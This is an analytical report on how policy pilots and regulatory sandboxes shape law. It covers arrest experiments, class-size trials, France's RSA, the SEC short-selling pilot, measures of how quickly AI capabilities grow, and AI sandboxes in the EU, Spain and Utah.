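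The original data did not show this. Victims interviewed by the researchers reported that about 60% of the Minneapolis suspects were unemployed, and arrest had seemed to work regardless of employment. If the later pattern is right, mandatory arrest put the partners of unemployed men at greater risk, and those women had no say in it. The number of additional assaults is hard to estimate because the laws applied to everyone in a state at once.

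*Effects of Research on Legal Policy in the Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Cohn, 1990) examines critics' argument that the researchers should have waited for replications before publicising the result. The written warning to legislatures was clear, but the publicity helped persuade police departments to adopt arrest policies and probably reached many more people than the warning did.

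### Small classes in California

The trial that inspired California's law took place in Tennessee, under conditions that California could not reproduce. The law came 11 years after the trial began, so the problem was not a hasty reading of the results.

*What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), the state's final evaluation, describes Tennessee's Project STAR. From 1985, the project randomly assigned about 6,000 children in 79 schools to a small class of 13 to 17 pupils, a regular class of 22 to 26, or a regular class with an aide. It also assigned teachers at random and kept the children in the same type of class from kindergarten to third grade. Children in small classes did better every year, and the gains were two to three times as large for minority and inner-city children. The economists Eric Hanushek and Alan Krueger disagreed about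 the results. Hanushek objected that nearly all of the benefit arose in kindergarten and first grade and was small for the cost. Krueger replied that the children might earn more as adults.

In 1996 California had the largest elementary classes in the country, averaging 29 pupils, and its fourth graders had just tied for last place on a national reading test. It also had a tax windfall, most of which it had to spend on schools. Governor Pete Wilson tied the money to class size partly to keep it out of pay negotiations with the teachers' unions. He signed the law in July, six weeks before most schools reopened. Districts received $650 for each child in a class of 20 or fewer, from kindergarten through third grade.

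A class of 20 is closer to Tennessee's regular class than to its small one. Tennessee also had enough teachers and spare rooms, whereas California suddenly needed about 18,000 more classrooms. Schools converted libraries and computer rooms, and some moved special education classes elsewhere. The number of teachers in these grades rose by 46% in three years, and the share without full credentials rose from 1.8% before the law to 12.5% in its second year. By 1998–99 that share was 21.2% in the schools with the most low-income pupils and 4.3% in those with the fewest. The groups of children who had gained most in Tennessee were therefore the most likely to have a teacher without full credentials in California.

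Bohrnstedt and Stecher could not establish whether the law had raised achievement. In 1998, when some third graders were still in large classes, 34% of those in small classes read above the national median, compared with 32% of those in large classes. Poor and minority children gained no more than anyone else. By 2000–01, 97% of children in the four grades were in small classes, so no proper comparison group remained. The evaluators instead compared children who had spent three years in small classes with children who had spent two, and found no difference. They could not study kindergarten or first grade, where Hanushek found the Tennessee gains, because the state did not test children in those grades.

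Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) later got round the problem by using year-to-year changes in enrolment, which make some classes smaller for reasons unrelated to school quality. They found that smaller classes raised scores in mathematics and reading, but that the influx of teachers with neither experience nor full certification reduced the benefit, particularly in schools with many poor minority pupils. The Public Policy Institute of California (2002) found little benefit in Los Angeles, where some pupils may have done worse, and larger gains in the next five biggest districts. The law seems to have helped, but least where the need was greatest, and by 2001–02 it was costing $1.6 billion a year.

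Wisconsin began its own programme in the same school year, as a pilot in high-poverty schools, with 15 pupils per teacher. It phased the programme in over five years and added teacher training and a more demanding curriculum. The evaluators found clear gains, largest for minority children, and the state made the programme permanent in 2001. The training and curriculum changes may account for part of those gains.

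### France's income top-up

Before 2009, a French person on the basic welfare benefit who took a job could keep part of the benefit for only 12 months. The *revenu de solidarité active* (RSA) removed the time limit. The first département, a unit of local government, began testing it in June 2007, and 33 eventually took part. In most test areas, someone who earned an extra €100 ended up €70 better off, for as long as their income stayed low.

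The official evaluation committee ruled out a lottery for practical and ethical reasons, and compared the test areas with similar areas nearby. Its interim report, in September 2008, found that people without work in the test areas had started jobs at a rate about 30% higher than in the comparison areas. The figure covered only five months, and the committee had warned that it could be biased. The government's bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, nevertheless described the data as consolidated and statistically significant. It also described the 30% as a gap in the employment rate, which is a much bigger claim than a difference in how many people without work found a job in a given period.

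The French Parliament passed the *Loi n° 2008-1249 généralisant le revenu de solidarité active* (Journal officiel, 2008) on 1 December 2008. Article 2 asked the government to report on the experiments by 1 June 2009, the day the national scheme began.

The Comité d'évaluation des expérimentations' *Rapport final sur l'évaluation des expérimentations rSa* (2009) gave the final figures that May. In the comparison areas, 3.1% of jobless claimants found work each month. The rate in the test areas was 0.28 percentage points higher, an increase of 9% (margin of error −6% to 25%). Waiting for these results would have taken about six months, and the committee accepted that it would have been more rigorous.

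The committee also had a reasonable defence of the decision, arguing that at worst the new top-up would encourage work no better than the old one. The RSA was also meant to raise the incomes of working people who had never claimed the basic benefit. Officials had estimated that effect with computer models because the experiments did not cover it. But this group made up nearly 2 million of the more than 3 million households that officials expected to qualify. The experiment that ministers cited in support of the reform, which was costed at €9.8 billion, therefore did not cover most of those households.

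France also lost a chance to learn, because the law ended the experiments on the day the national scheme started. The two systems differed most after 12 months in work, when the old top-up stopped. The evaluators could barely measure that difference, because some tests were too short and others lacked matching figures from the comparison areas.

### Short selling on American stock markets

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. Many people blamed short sellers for the crash of 1929. From 1938, American rules allowed short sales in listed shares only when the price had last moved up, to stop short sellers from pushing a falling price lower.

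In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, decided to test whether these limits did any good. *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), by SEC staff economists, describes the design. They ranked the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, by trading volume within each exchange, and lifted the limits on every third company's shares from 2 May 2005. The selected companies were statistically similar to the rest beforehand, although the selection was not strictly random.

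Short selling made up a slightly larger share of trading once the limits were gone. Shares were no harder to trade and no more volatile from day to day. Prices swung a little more within the day, but upward and downward swings increased alike, which suggests that short sellers were not forcing prices down. Of 12 outside experts at a public meeting in September 2006, nine explicitly supported ending the limits and the other three gave no direct opinion, according to a speech published by the SEC (2006).

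The SEC proposed repeal that December, and the limits ended on 6 July 2007. The total lag was 2.2 years, about as short as the RSA's, but here the commissioners had the final results before they voted.

The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007), which repealed price limits on short selling, also records a warning from the New York Stock Exchange that the pilot could not show what would happen in an unusually steep fall, because none had occurred while it ran. The exchange wanted markets to be free to restore limits in such conditions. Another commenter suggested a 10% "circuit breaker", a rule that would take effect only in a major collapse. The SEC rejected both proposals because it wanted one simple rule for all markets, though it kept its emergency powers.

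The financial crisis began at about the same time, and some critics blamed the repeal for the market falls that followed. In September 2008 the SEC imposed emergency bans on short selling (*Are Short Selling Restrictions Effective*, 2023). In February 2010 it voted three to two to bring back a limited version of the old rule (Mondaq, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Regulation SHO*, 2010). Under this version, if a share falls by 10% in a day, short sellers must offer it above the best available bid for the rest of that day and the next. Compliance was due in November 2010, but the SEC later postponed it to 28 February 2011 (SEC, *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, 2010).

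The reversal doesn't prove that the repeal did harm. In *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, which contains the new rule, the SEC's commissioners noted that prices had also fallen steeply in countries that had kept their limits. They justified the rule largely by the need to restore investors' confidence, and chose not to pilot it. Staff estimated that it would have applied to about 4% of shares on an average day between 2001 and 2009, and to 1.3% in calmer years. So the SEC still followed the pilot's conclusion for most shares on most days.

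| Test | Start | Main result | Rule adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis, arrests | March 1981 | April 1984 | State laws during the 1980s | Varied by state |
| Tennessee, class size | 1985 | About 1990 | July 1996 (California) | 1996–97 school year |
| France, RSA | June 2007 | May 2009 (interim September 2008) | December 2008 | June 2009 |
| US short selling, repeal | May 2005 | September 2006 (final February 2007) | June 2007 | July 2007 |

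### Why first results mislead

Chance explains part of it. Suppose the RSA's true effect was 9%, the final estimate. The final margin of error was about 15 points either way, and figures covering only five months could easily have had a margin twice as wide, about 31 points. An estimate is statistically significant only if it is larger than its margin of error. On those assumptions, any early result strong enough to pass the test would have been more than three times too large. Politicians seldom rush to act on a weak result, so the early findings that become law are more likely than others to be exaggerated. (Preliminary figures can also be wrong in the direction that suits their sponsor, as with the early New Jersey results that President Nixon's officials released in 1970.)

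Places that volunteer for a test are rarely typical. French départements picked their own test areas, some for being representative and others for being exemplary. China's richer test sites are a more extreme case.

Governments also have an interest in good news about their own policies, since they usually pay for the evaluations. Vaganay (2014), in *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence*, looked for effects of this interest in more than 230 British pilots run by four departments between 1997 and 2010. Pilots of reforms to which the government was known to be committed were significantly shorter than pilots of other reforms. Commitment had no significant effect on which areas the departments chose or how fully the evaluators reported their results.

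That is milder than the bias researchers have found in industry-funded drug trials. But the finding on reporting rests on a close reading of only six evaluations, and Vaganay complained of poor reports and of research decisions that outsiders could not see. The finding about length is more useful here, because a government committed to a policy can stop a test early without having to falsify anything, and a shorter test is more likely to produce a misleading result.

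Effects often shrink when a policy spreads. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos, two of the researchers who followed up the American cities' letters, compared nudges published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American nudge units, the government teams and contractors that test such changes on the public. The published nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, against 1.4 points for the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Much of the apparent shrinkage was therefore not caused by scaling up.

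In California, by contrast, the policy's scale changed how it worked. Schools in a trial with 6,000 children can hire good teachers without reducing the supply for other schools, but schools in a programme for nearly 2 million cannot. Even well-run small trials can miss such effects entirely. A trial can also affect its control group. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020) argue that the short-selling pilot may have done this, in which case comparing the pilot shares with the control group would miss part of what lifting the limits did.

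### The cost of waiting

Sherman and Berk pointed out that police officers could not wait for more research before deciding what to do at the next call. They had reason to worry about delay, since an earlier study of spouse killings found that police had intervened at least once in the two years before the killing in 85% of cases, and five or more times in 54%. The study could not show whether more arrests would have saved anyone, but no trial supported the existing practice of doing little either.

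Some fast decisions have also held up well, such as Britain's same-day change of guidance on dexamethasone. Any delay would have led to more deaths, and hospitals went on to use the drug much as the RECOVERY researchers had.

Speed therefore seems to matter less than how closely the law matches the test. State legislatures made arrest compulsory statewide because of a finding about arrests in one city. The evidence supported a narrower law, which Sherman and Berk recommended, letting police arrest without a warrant or a signed complaint from the victim. California adopted a larger class size than the one tested and lacked the teachers to staff the classes, and France extended the RSA to people the experiment had left out. The SEC lifted the same limits as in its pilot, and later had to adjust the rule only for conditions the pilot had not covered.

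How easily a government can change a policy also matters. The SEC could rewrite its rule within three years because it needed only a vote of its own commissioners. California's programme was so popular with parents and teachers that none of the 38 districts surveyed in 2002 planned to drop it, although most reported that it cost them more than the state paid. That year, Bohrnstedt and Stecher recommended that the state run controlled trials of even smaller classes in its poorest schools. The state could have started with such trials in 1996, when it still had plenty of large classes for comparison.

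## How much does AI change while a pilot runs?

The average Chinese policy experiment lasted 27 months. If AI keeps improving at its 2019 to 2025 rate, the length of the software tasks it can complete will grow about 14-fold over 27 months, or nearly 80-fold at the faster rate of recent years. These figures cover a narrow kind of work, so they are a poor guide to how much more useful or dangerous AI will become. But they help explain why a result about one AI system can go out of date within months.

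### How long a task AI can complete

The measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete a set of tasks as fast as they can, and records how long each task takes them. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own, then try each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

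The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later retested some of the models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time turned out to depend on both the period and the tasks:

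| Models released | Older set, 170 tasks | Newer set, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older estimates for the first models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time as four months, close to the 131 days in the table.

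The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The data are weakest for long tasks. The newer set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

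A tenfold gain in time horizon also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### A broader index and a test of paid work

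A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that it also can't separate bad models from very bad ones, since both score zero. Their research group, Epoch AI, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing models that have taken more than one, and gives models higher scores for doing well on harder benchmarks.

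*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put the record index score at 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. At that rate, it would rise about 32 points during a 27-month pilot and 84 points over a six-year lag. The scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 174 is not twice as capable as one that scores 87, and the index has no doubling time. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own an abstract number and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

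The Remote Labor Index is easier to interpret. It measures how often AI agents match or beat human professionals on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

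The success rate rose more than 16-fold in about 13 months, while the failure rate fell by only 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. Both figures are correct, and a campaigner could cite either. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't rise 16-fold again. The index also counts a nearly acceptable project as a failure, which can make progress look slow at first and sudden later.

### The growth calculation

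For a measure that doubles at a steady rate, the change over a given lag is:

growth factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

At a doubling time of seven months, a 27-month pilot covers 27 ÷ 7 = 3.9 doublings, or about 14-fold growth. The table shows the same calculation for METR's faster rates and for six years, the median wait for the Medicare models that went national.

| Doubling time | Growth in 27 months | Growth in six years |
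|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14-fold | 1,250-fold |
| 131 days | 77-fold | 110,000-fold |
| 89 days | 600-fold | 26 million-fold |

The six-year column probably stretches the formula too far. With a doubling time of 131 days, a system that can now do one-hour tasks would, after six years, be able to do tasks that take a person about 55 years of full-time work. Nobody could time a person on such a task, and it is unclear what the task would be. Small differences in the doubling time also produce very large differences in the forecast.

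The formula does better over a shorter period. METR puts the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, at 320 minutes. This 91-fold growth falls between the roughly 24-fold growth predicted by a seven-month doubling time and the roughly 170-fold growth predicted by a 131-day one. Each doubling time is an average over many models, so any two may be above or below the trend.

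The rate may also change, because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from inside the company. Its main finding, as Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, measured with an internal version of the Epoch index. The assessment attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding is right, assuming a constant doubling time could understate how much AI will change during a pilot that starts now.

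### Why a bigger number may not mean more use or more risk

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before, but others at METR disagree.

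Cotra roughly estimates that making AI researchers ten times faster would only double the pace of AI progress, but calls the assumptions very uncertain. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. To double the overall pace with algorithms alone, researchers would have to improve them perhaps two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. It has to speed up even more as the easy ideas run out, so Cotra settles on about tenfold.

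The measures also favour the work that AI companies find easiest to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can train models by rewarding correct answers in these fields, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to appear. METR's November update included some tasks of that harder kind, including one in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

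Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the usual extrapolations are far too high for real work. Naam relies on figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) about how the companies' own staff use AI. Naam converted Epoch index scores into METR-style time horizons at 80% success and got 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes.

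That comparison overstates the gap because it compares the best available models with those OpenAI's staff were using. When Naam compared the same models, the gap was 33-fold. Eighty percent is also a demanding standard, and some of the internal requests may have been impossible for anyone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. The gap is still large, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The 14-fold figure could therefore be too high for the work that most laws concern.

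The link to risk is even weaker. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI will displace or how likely AI is to escape human control. Harm also depends on who uses a system and what safeguards are in place.

Risk may also rise suddenly even if a model's time horizon grows smoothly. Suppose a dangerous project takes an expert 20 hours, and a model's horizon on such work is one hour when a pilot begins. If the horizon grows 14-fold over the 27-month pilot, it reaches 14 hours, and the model will usually fail at the project. Seven months later the horizon is 28 hours, and the model will usually succeed. A regulator who measured the danger at the end of the pilot would have found it fairly small.

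### A trial that went out of date

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools helped experienced programmers. Sixteen developers from major open-source projects listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%), though the developers had believed it was making them faster.

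METR followed this with a larger trial using the AI tools of late 2025. METR (2026) published the results that February:

| Trial | Change in time when developers could use AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the original developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year. Neither later result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect, so the follow-up cast doubt on the old figure without establishing a reliable new one. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by the time of the follow-up, and by more than the table suggests.

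AI had become too useful for the trial to work properly. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time, because they might have been randomly assigned to do them without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. METR is now changing the design.

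In the METR trial, the control condition became less acceptable as the technology improved. The Individual Budgets pilot had a milder version of this problem after the minister promised budgets to everyone. A long AI pilot is likely to have the same problem, even without an announcement like the minister's.

If a government took as long to act on the first METR trial as Britain took to act on the Individual Budgets result, it would pass a law based on that trial in about 2031. But METR showed in less than a year that the trial's finding no longer held.

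### Which findings last?

Pilots can produce findings about an AI system, such as its error rate, or about people and institutions, such as whether reviewers catch errors or whether firms report incidents. Findings about people and institutions should stay valid longer, because people and their incentives change more slowly than AI models. The evidence mostly supports this.

| Finding | Date | What happened later |
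|---|---|---|
| The best AI agent completes 2.5% of freelance projects | October 2025 | 41.3% by November 2026 |
| AI tools slow experienced developers by 19% | 2025 | Probably reversed by late 2025 |
| Guaranteed incomes reduce work a little | 1970s | Similar effect in the OpenResearch trial, reported in 2024 |
| Arrest reduces repeat domestic violence | 1984 | No better than the alternatives in several cities by about 1990 |

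Findings about what AI can't do go out of date fastest. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still reported that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Experts' forecasts didn't last much longer. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too low.

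Findings that AI can do something are more durable. A later model may refuse a task that an earlier one completed, or do it worse, but the task remains possible. This difference matters most for safety tests, because a regulator usually wants to know that a system can't help with something dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could no longer rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons, although they had not proved that the models could.

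Researchers may be unable to recheck an old result. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models on the larger set of tasks, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

The income experiments are the best evidence that findings about people last, because the economy changed so much in the half century before OpenResearch's trial. The Minneapolis arrest finding is a warning, though, because it failed mainly due to a change of place rather than the passage of time.

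Findings about companies' incentives may also last. Drug companies were often slow to finish confirmatory trials once they could sell a drug, for a reason that did not depend on any particular drug's chemistry. Anthropic said it made the redactions because publishing the evidence could help its competitors, and AI companies will likely still have that concern when they release their next models. Whether firms report incidents probably depends on similar incentives, such as the penalty for staying silent and the harm to their reputation, so a well-run pilot of incident reporting could stay useful through several generations of AI.

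People's behaviour when they work with AI is less stable. The METR trials studied people, but their result still went out of date because the tool changed. Pilot findings about human reviewers could go out of date for the same reason. Suppose the system in a pilot makes errors in 10 of every 100 documents and reviewers catch eight. If a better system makes an error in only one of every 100, reviewers may read less carefully, and the error may be harder to spot. The pilot's 80% catch rate could then be badly wrong, even with the same reviewers following the same rules.

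## What have AI sandboxes and trials changed in law so far?

AI sandboxes and trials have changed very little in law so far. The largest law to follow an AI pilot is the European Union's AI Act, and its main duties will apply more than eight years after that pilot began. Utah's narrow law on mental health chatbots took effect within ten months of the state opening an AI office, but legislators did not wait for test results. Spain and Britain have tested real AI products under supervision and published guidelines and recommendations. South Korea's amendment on personal data, passed in August 2026, is the closest any country has come to turning an AI sandbox exemption into a general rule.

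### From a questionnaire to the AI Act

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. They included an assessment list of questions that organisations could ask about their own systems, such as whether independent third parties could audit them. The Commission piloted the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and more than 350 stakeholders took part, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020). Participants tried the list and sent feedback through an online survey, as SCL's *European Commission launches pilot stage of trustworthy AI assessment guidelines* (2019) describes. The expert group presented a revised list on 17 July 2020.

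This test was much weaker than the randomised trials of income or welfare policy, because its participants were volunteers and it had no comparison group. Participants could tell the Commission whether the questions made sense, but not whether answering them made an AI system safer. The final version, published as the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), was a voluntary tool.

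The pilot still had some influence on the law. In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission reported that the feedback had shown that existing laws in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. When it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it presented the duties for high-risk systems as derived from the guidelines that the 350 organisations had piloted.

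But politicians decided to legislate before the pilot had results. In July 2019, about three weeks after it opened, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president. The pilot therefore helped to fill in the details of a law already planned, much as the Individual Budgets pilot did in England.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot of the assessment list opens | 26 June 2019 | |
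| Revised list published | 17 July 2020 | 1.1 years (pilot length) |
| AI Act adopted | 13 June 2024 | 3.9 years (decision lag) |
| Duties for high-risk uses apply | 2 December 2027 | 3.5 years (commencement lag) |
| Total lag | | 8.4 years |

(The steps appear to add up to 8.5 years because of rounding.) High-risk uses include screening job applicants. Companies that build high-risk AI into products with their own safety rules, such as toys, have until 2 August 2028 to comply, which makes the total lag 9.1 years.

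The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added one later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). That chapter, which the pilot had not prepared, has applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk duties that the pilot did prepare will apply.

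### Why the duties slipped

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The duties are broad, and companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to work out what they meant in practice. Regulators presume that a system complies with the Act if it meets the official standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026.

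The EU responded with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply. The process took eight months, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. The approaching deadline probably helped, as did the fact that a postponement is less demanding for companies than a new duty.

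Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change. But the postponement makes sense if the main problem was missing standards. It also gives regulators time to learn from companies that try to comply early, which is part of the purpose of the Act's sandboxes.

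### Sandboxes inside the Act

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up AI sandboxes. This reverses the usual order, because the rules came first and the experiments are supposed to improve them. Participation is voluntary and open to systems that are not high-risk. In *AI and regulatory sandboxes* (Hodge, 2026), a lawyer explains that a company that follows its agreed test plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines during the test but remains liable for any damage.

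Most governments were slow to start. Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, reports a count by the academic Deirdre Ahern from August 2025:

| Progress by August 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | 1 (Spain) |
| Setting one up | 5 |
| Had announced an intention to | 4 |
| Had not communicated any plans | 16 |

The figures account for 26 of the 27 members. By March 2026, Hodge reported that "several" countries had a sandbox, without giving a number. The Omnibus postponed the original deadline of 2 August 2026 by a year. It also allows the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox.

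Unlike most of the sandboxes described earlier, these have a formal way to propose changes to the law based on their results. Sandbox reports must include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). This requirement is stronger than any in the Commission's recommendation on sandboxes in other fields, but nobody has to act on the reports' recommendations.

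A country that meets the new deadline exactly will open its sandbox four months before the first high-risk duties apply, so even a six-month test would finish after companies had to comply. Regulators can still use early lessons to improve their guidance, but any change to the duties themselves would have to go through the EU's legislative process, and companies would already be bound by the old version.

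*Testbed Europe* also argues that the Act sets up a permanent state of experimentation, which makes the rules less stable than they look. That could be a strength when the technology changes so fast, but companies would have to keep up with the changing rules. The blog post also acknowledges that much of the system does not operate yet.

### Spain's 12 systems

In November 2023, seven months before the EU adopted the AI Act, Spain's government issued a decree creating an AI sandbox. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025, the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, published guidelines based on that experience on how to comply with the Act.

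The guidelines were published less than a year after the first participants joined, which is quick, but they are not binding. They explain duties that the EU had already adopted and that will not apply until two years after the guidelines appeared. The Commission had proposed postponing those duties only a month before the guidelines came out.

Twelve systems are probably enough to show which requirements confuse companies or cost too much, but they can't show whether the requirements protect anyone. To find out, researchers would have to track the systems in ordinary use and compare them with similar systems that did not meet the requirements, and few companies would want their systems in the second group.

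Other countries can copy Spain's guidelines or interpret the Act differently. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more money and staff than others, and that companies may seek out the least strict sandbox. If that happens, regulators may learn least from the sandboxes that attract the most companies.

### Utah's chatbot law

A 2024 Utah law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's commerce department. The office runs a "learning laboratory", where officials study one use of AI at a time and recommend legislation. It can also sign agreements that relax particular rules for a company while it tests a product. Banta (2026) writes in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* that the aim is to find out where the state might need more regulation.

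The office opened in July 2024 and chose mental health as its first subject. The legislature then passed House Bill 452, which the governor signed on 25 March 2025 and which took effect on 7 May. Under the law, the company behind a mental health chatbot must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI and not a person;
- not sell their health information or what they type, with a few exceptions;
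- not use what they type to choose which advertisements to show them.

The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation.

Ten months from opening an office to enforcing a law is remarkably fast. The office had studied the subject, but nobody had run a trial of the new duties. It is still unknown whether telling people that a chatbot is an AI makes them safer, or whether they take much notice. The legislature acted on a problem it thought it understood, as it might in any other field.

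That may have been reasonable here. Disclosure and privacy duties cost little to comply with, so a mistake would do little harm, and they don't depend on how capable the chatbot is.

### The prescribing pilots

Utah's medical pilots are closer to real trials. In January 2026 the state announced that it would let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. On 5 October 2026 it went further and allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how the oversight loosens in three stages:

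| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews decisions after the AI has made them |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

If a physician checks 100 patients and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients with no serious errors, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of cases.) That limit might be low enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild. For a drug that can kill, one error in every 170 patients would be far too many, so a pilot of the same size would be much weaker evidence of safety.

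The physicians can stop a bad prescription in the first stage, but in the second the patient may already have it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and relaxes only the rules it names. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and it can't sell patients' data. It must follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, and all the parties have to sign any change, so the company can't replace the tested method on its own partway through.

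If the relevant law changes during the test, the state may require a new version of the agreement, and the agreement ends if the parties can't settle on one. The state also says it does not endorse the product, and the company must not imply otherwise in its advertising.

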